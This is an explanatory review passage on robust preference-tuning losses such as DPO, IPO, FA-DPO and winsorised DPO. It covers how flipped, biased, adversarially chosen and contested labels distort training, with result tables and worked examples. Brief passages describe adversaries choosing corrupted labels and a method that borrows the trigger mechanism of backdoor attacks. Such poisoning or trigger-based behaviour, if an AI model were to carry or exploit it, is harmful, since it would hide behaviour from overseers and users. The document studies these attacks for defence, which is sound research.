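In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) searched for objectives using data with flipped labels. They replaced DPO's KL penalty with a more general measure of distance, taken from the optimisation method mirror descent, and represented both the loss and this measure with small neural networks. At each step, they trained 256 agents with slightly different objectives and adjusted the networks towards the objectives whose agents earned more reward.

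The task was to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk without using one leg. The robot's score was 1,700 before preference training, and a robot trained directly on the true reward scored 3,900. The table gives average scores by the share of labels flipped.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| Supervised training on labelled winners | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
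| Gradual switch from supervised to preference training | 3,625 | 3,443 | 1,988 |
| Objective found with 30% flips | 3,931 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

With 30% of labels flipped, DPO left the robot performing worse than when it started, while the learned objective kept most of its performance. The learned objective combines supervised training with a preference term whose gradient is smallest when the model favours the labelled loser and grows as the model favours the labelled winner more strongly. The search therefore found the principle behind redescending losses, although nobody had built it in. The search could also select objectives by their true reward, an advantage that preference tuning lacks.

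When Alfano and colleagues used the learned objectives to train language models, those with a learned loss function performed poorly. The researchers suggest that these objectives had overfitted to the robot task, where the data covered most situations, and had irregular shapes outside the range of values seen during the search.

The gradual switch, which starts with supervised training and moves most of the weight to a preference loss near the end, did transfer. The preference loss has no reference model, so preference training effectively starts from the margins set by the supervised stage. On Mistral-7B, the best version won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 32.8% for DPO, but the lead shrank to about one point after correcting for response length. These tests used the original labels without added flips. On the robot task with 30% of labels flipped, the gradual switch beat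 DPO but did no better than supervised training alone.

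## Adversarial, systematic and contested labels

Most tests of robust losses flip labels at random. Real annotators make mistakes that follow patterns, attackers choose which labels to change, and some labels reflect disagreement between people rather than an error. The guarantees for uniform flips do not cover these cases.

### When errors depend on the pair

Under a symmetric loss, a flip rate of ε(z) on pair z gives that pair's clean loss a weight of 1 − 2ε(z). Every pair has the same weight when flips are uniform, but when the flip rate varies, a pair with a rate of 10% has a weight of 0.8 and one with a rate of 40% has a weight of 0.2. If the flip rate is above one half, the weight is negative, so the model lowers its loss by ordering the pair wrongly.

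Suppose annotators are biased towards longer responses. In 800 of 1,000 pairs the longer response is better, and they mislabel 5% of these. In the other 200 the shorter response is better, and they mislabel 60%. The average flip rate is 16%, but the two groups have weights of 0.9 and −0.2. A model that orders every pair correctly disagrees with 16% of the labels, while a model that always prefers the longer response disagrees with 12%. If all margins are the same size, every symmetric loss that falls with the margin is lower for the second model.

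If the annotators mislabelled 40% of the 200 pairs instead, a model that could fit every pair would order them all correctly. A more limited model might not, because getting 45 more of the other 800 pairs right would outweigh getting all 200 wrong.

Training with the logistic loss also produces the wrong order when most labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the margin that minimises DPO's loss on each pair as log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of noisy labels that favour a response. If careful judges favour a response 70% of the time and the flip rate is 60%, q is 46%, and this margin falls from 0.85 with clean labels to −0.16. The sigmoid loss does worse here because it pushes the margin towards minus infinity.

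A loss that depends only on the margin cannot correct for bias that reverses most of the labels. If response A is better but bias reverses 60% of the labels, the labels look exactly as they would if B were better and 40% were reversed. Telling the two cases apart requires other information, such as features of the responses, the annotators' identities or a set of checked labels.

Some pair-dependent noise is milder. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies "uncertain" labels, which favour the better response with probability σ(α × reward gap). At α = ½, labels are wrong 38% of the time when the gap is 1 and 18% when it is 3, compared with 27% and 5% under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Labels are never wrong more than half the time, so the noise preserves the correct order. For DPO, this noise only multiplies every optimal margin by α, and multiplying β by α would cancel the effect.

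Zhu and colleagues correct for noise by weighting individual tokens. They show that flipped labels bias the gradient by the average product of the flip rate ε(z) and the difference between the gradients for the reversed and correct labels. Under the logistic loss, this difference is the gradient of the margin, so the bias does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. In their theory, tokens with a high flip rate and a large gradient get less weight. The flip rates are unknown and the gradients take a lot of computation, so the method uses the rank of each token's probability within the batch instead.

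### Labels chosen by an adversary

In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) let an adversary choose the labels. They study linear classifiers with no intercept, as Long and Servedio did. Their benchmark, opt, is the lowest error rate that any such classifier achieves on the corrupted labels.

Without assumptions about the inputs, doing even slightly better than chance is computationally intractable. The analysis therefore assumes that the inputs have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. Every two-dimensional projection must also have enough probability near the centre and not too much in the tails. Gaussian and other log-concave distributions qualify, as do some with heavy tails.

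Under these conditions, stochastic gradient descent on a sigmoid loss finds a classifier whose error is at most a constant times opt, plus a small δ, using roughly d/δ⁴ examples in d dimensions. The weight vector has a fixed length of one, and the loss is σ(−m/τ), where τ sets its width. At a suitable width, the gradient is close to zero only near the best classifier or its exact opposite, so gradient descent cannot get stuck anywhere else. It did get stuck on the sigmoid loss in the earlier ten-comparison example, but there one extreme input dominated the data, and these conditions rule that out.

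Convex losses cannot match this guarantee. For Gaussian inputs, Diakonikolas and colleagues flip labels on points far from the origin so that minimising any convex loss that never increases with the margin gives an error of at least a constant times opt × √log(1/opt). The factor √log(1/opt) becomes log(1/opt) for some log-concave distributions, and the gap is wider still for heavy tails. The same flips work against all these losses, whereas Long and Servedio needed a different dataset for each loss and flip rate.

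In a two-dimensional example of this effect, the inputs are Gaussian and the correct label is the sign of the second coordinate. An adversary reverses 1% of the labels, choosing points where the first coordinate is very large or very negative and the reversed label matches that coordinate's sign. The unhinged loss fits a classifier whose weights follow the average of label × features, so these flips tilt its boundary enough to misclassify 2.2% of points. If the adversary reverses only 0.01% of labels, the classifier misclassifies 0.032% of points, which is 3.2 times the share of flips. With 1% of labels reversed, a classifier trained with a sigmoid loss of width 0.1 misclassifies only about 0.4%, because this loss relies mainly on points near the boundary, which determine the boundary's direction more precisely.

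The right width for the sigmoid depends on the noise. A very wide sigmoid is nearly the unhinged loss, and a very narrow one depends on a thin band of points whose labels the adversary could reverse. If every point's flip rate is safely below one half, any sufficiently small width works. In preference tuning, changing β has a similar effect on the sigmoid loss, but an attacker who knows the loss could target pairs on which the model is undecided.

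The theorem describes how error scales when wrong labels are very rare. Its constants are so loose that, for Gaussian inputs, the central lemma applies only if fewer than one label in a billion is wrong. Even if the constant were 3, the guarantee would be useless at 20% noise. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers. The SquareχPO guarantee covers arbitrary corruption with any policy class, but its error grows as the square root of the corrupted share.

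*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) uses "adversarial" in a different sense. The adversary shifts the inputs by up to a distance γ when the classifier is in use, but does not change the labels. For a linear classifier with weights of length one, any margin of γ or less counts as an error. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex surrogate is calibrated for this error with linear classifiers. When both labels are equally likely, a convex loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where a small shift can make the classifier wrong whichever label is correct.

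The ordinary sigmoid and ramp losses are not calibrated for this goal either, because with evenly split labels their expected loss is the same at every margin. Shifting the curve to the right solves the problem. With a shift of 1, the expected sigmoid loss is 0.73 at a margin of zero and falls towards 0.5 on either side, so minimising it moves the margin away from zero. Bao and colleagues give conditions under which such losses are calibrated. In their illustration, 1.2% of examples lay within reach of the adversary under a shifted ramp loss and 10.4% under a shifted hinge loss. Convex losses can also be calibrated if no example has nearly evenly split labels. In preference tuning, this result would apply to small changes in the responses, not to wrong labels.

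### Predicting which labels are wrong

Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, uses the same bounded likelihood loss as UDPO but estimates a separate flip rate ε(z) for each pair. A logistic regression predicts this rate from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. For each feature, it uses the average of the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses does not change the estimate. The method first fits this flip model with the help of a partly trained policy, then alternates between updating the flip model and the policy.

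The paper proves that the loss has the same minimiser as DPO on clean labels if the flip rates are known and none equals one half. It also proves that gradient descent quickly finds the right flip model if the policy already predicts the true preferences and none of them is close to 50–50. Neither proof covers learning the policy and the flip model together. Replacing every flip rate ε with 1 − ε and reversing every preference leaves the loss unchanged, so a completely reversed solution fits the labels equally well. The warm-up helps to avoid this solution. With 20% of labels flipped on the Golden HH dialogue data, it raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

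To simulate biased annotators, the researchers scored each pair with a logistic model of similar features and reversed the label of every pair that scored above 0.8. Each pair's flip rate was therefore either 0% or 100%. A model that learns from these labels without correcting them should misrank the kinds of pairs whose labels were flipped and rank the rest correctly. The table compares this prediction with Pythia-1B's accuracy on clean held-out pairs from Golden HH.

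| Labels flipped | Predicted without correction | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

The four methods that ignore the pair's features all came within eight points of the prediction. ROPO's partly non-convex loss and its filter gave little protection, although both had helped against random flips.

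The test favors FA-DPO because the errors came from a model much like its own. In a harder version, FA-DPO saw only the length features, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities, so length explained most of the simulated bias. A bias towards flattery or a confident tone might be unrelated to length.

On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached an accuracy of 78.9% with FA-DPO, 66.6% with ROPO and 65.0% with DPO. With no added flips, Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.1% with FA-DPO and 68.2% with DPO, but the win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%. These figures show little sign that modelling the errors already in the dataset led to better responses.

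Another method, CNRPO, targets several biases at once. According to *One Goal, Many Challenges*, it borrows from backdoor attacks, which teach a model to behave differently when a trigger appears. CNRPO uses this mechanism to learn the biases within a single model and separate them from the main preferences. Its experiments also used synthetic noise.

### Worst-case labellers and winsorised losses

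Other methods try to limit the damage without predicting errors from features. *Self-Concordant Preference Learning from Noisy Labels* (Shankar and Fiterau, 2025) seeks the best model when an adversary supplies the labels, using what it calls concordant losses. In convex optimisation, a function is self-concordant if its curvature changes slowly relative to the curvature itself, so that |f‴| ≤ 2(f″)^(3/2). The logistic loss violates this bound at large margins; at a margin of 10, its third derivative is about 74 times the limit. Shankar and Fiterau report that their method was more effective than common algorithms at various noise levels.

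Planning for an adversary does not necessarily reduce the influence of wrong labels, as Wu, Qian and colleagues' listwise method illustrates.

Winsorized DPO (wDPO), from March 2026, treats the direction and the size of a bad update as separate problems. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is its revised version. After a warm-up, the method mixes a second loss into the original loss on a limited number of pairs whose updates conflict with the preferences the model is learning. If the second loss were the logistic loss for the opposite label, an equal mix would reduce the gradient weight at a margin of −5 from 0.99 to 0.49, and a larger share of the second loss could reverse the update.

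The second part winsorises the highest losses in a batch. Standard winsorising replaces values beyond a cutoff with the cutoff itself. A hard cap of 3 on the logistic loss would remove the gradient from every pair with a margin below −2.95, much as the ramp loss ignores very negative margins. Liu and colleagues use a soft cap that adapts to the batch and keeps some gradient on difficult pairs, which may have correct labels.

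They tested four base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and report improvements over DPO and its robust variants, especially with flipped labels. A benchmark listing gives the method a win rate of 90.2% on a 30,000-pair version of the dataset, but a single score does not show how much each of the two changes contributed.

Both changes rely on the model's own margins, so they work best against scattered errors. If most annotators share a bias, the model will learn it early on, and the labels that conflict with its learned preferences may be the correct ones. Redescending losses have the same problem, since they would give the least weight to labels from annotators who resisted the bias.

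### Labels that are neither right nor wrong

Some pairs have no correct label. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a personal question and 40% prefer a gentle one. An annotator who chooses the gentle answer has not made a mistake, but the label is identical to one from an annotator who prefers the blunt answer and chooses the gentle one by accident.

The table shows the effect of several losses on this pair, given unlimited labels. The last column gives the blunt answer's share of the total probability that the policy assigns to the two answers, assuming that β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns them equal probability.

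| Loss | Best margin | Share for the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0 | 50% |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.20 | 88% |
| Logistic (DPO), Savage | 0.41 | 98% |
| Ramp | 1 or more | over 99.99% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 2.04 | nearly 100% |
| Sigmoid | no limit | 100% |

When labels split 60–40 between two answers, the sigmoid loss trains the model to prefer the majority answer with certainty. Liang and colleagues kept some logistic loss partly for this reason, hoping to avoid discrimination against minorities. Smaller values of α give the logistic term more influence, and Liang and colleagues attribute the better dialogue results at those values to more diverse answers.

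At the default setting, however, the combined loss predicts that 88% of people prefer the blunt answer. The filter also disadvantages minorities because it removes the pairs with the highest losses, which are likely to include minority preferences.

Even with the plain logistic loss, the policy does not reflect the 60–40 split. The loss's margin implies the correct 60%, but dividing that margin by β = 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, or 58 to 1. The policy would match the split only at β = 1. The choice of β therefore removes most of the minority's share even without a robust loss.

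A soft loss helps only if the data contain evidence of disagreement. With one label per pair, the logistic loss may not learn how annotators' preferences are split. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), models trained with DPO on clear preferences between Chinese–English translations gave most held-out tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. Training on tied pairs as well brought the estimates closer to 0.5.

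The Savage loss has the same best margin as the logistic loss, so it would preserve a disagreement that training had fitted well. The minority's views are more likely to be lost when they concern a separate set of prompts and the model first learns the majority's view from other pairs. The Savage and sigmoid losses then discount the minority's labels, whereas the logistic loss gives them extra weight. Deleting such labels, as *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* does with suspected errors in Anthropic's data, removes the minority's influence entirely.

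There is also a good case for the robust losses. If everyone prefers the same response but 40% of labels are flipped, the labels again split 60–40. The logistic loss then fits the flipped labels as if they were a large minority opinion, and gives the better response a margin of only 0.41. If the prompt asks for a stranger's home address, a model trained to so small a margin may still give it out. Nishimori and colleagues argue that the correct ranking is enough to improve the policy, and where people broadly agree on what is better, the size of the majority matters little.

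When a pair has a 60–40 preference split, DPO-PRO leaves the policy at the reference model, so training doesn't push it toward either response. Kim and colleagues describe this as penalising overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. The resulting policy is neutral between the two responses only if the reference model was.

Collecting more votes on each pair would measure the split more accurately but would not explain it. Asking the same people again would help, because they should usually repeat a real preference but often not a careless error. However, most preference datasets do not include repeated judgements by the same person, and repetition would not distinguish a consistent bias from a real preference.
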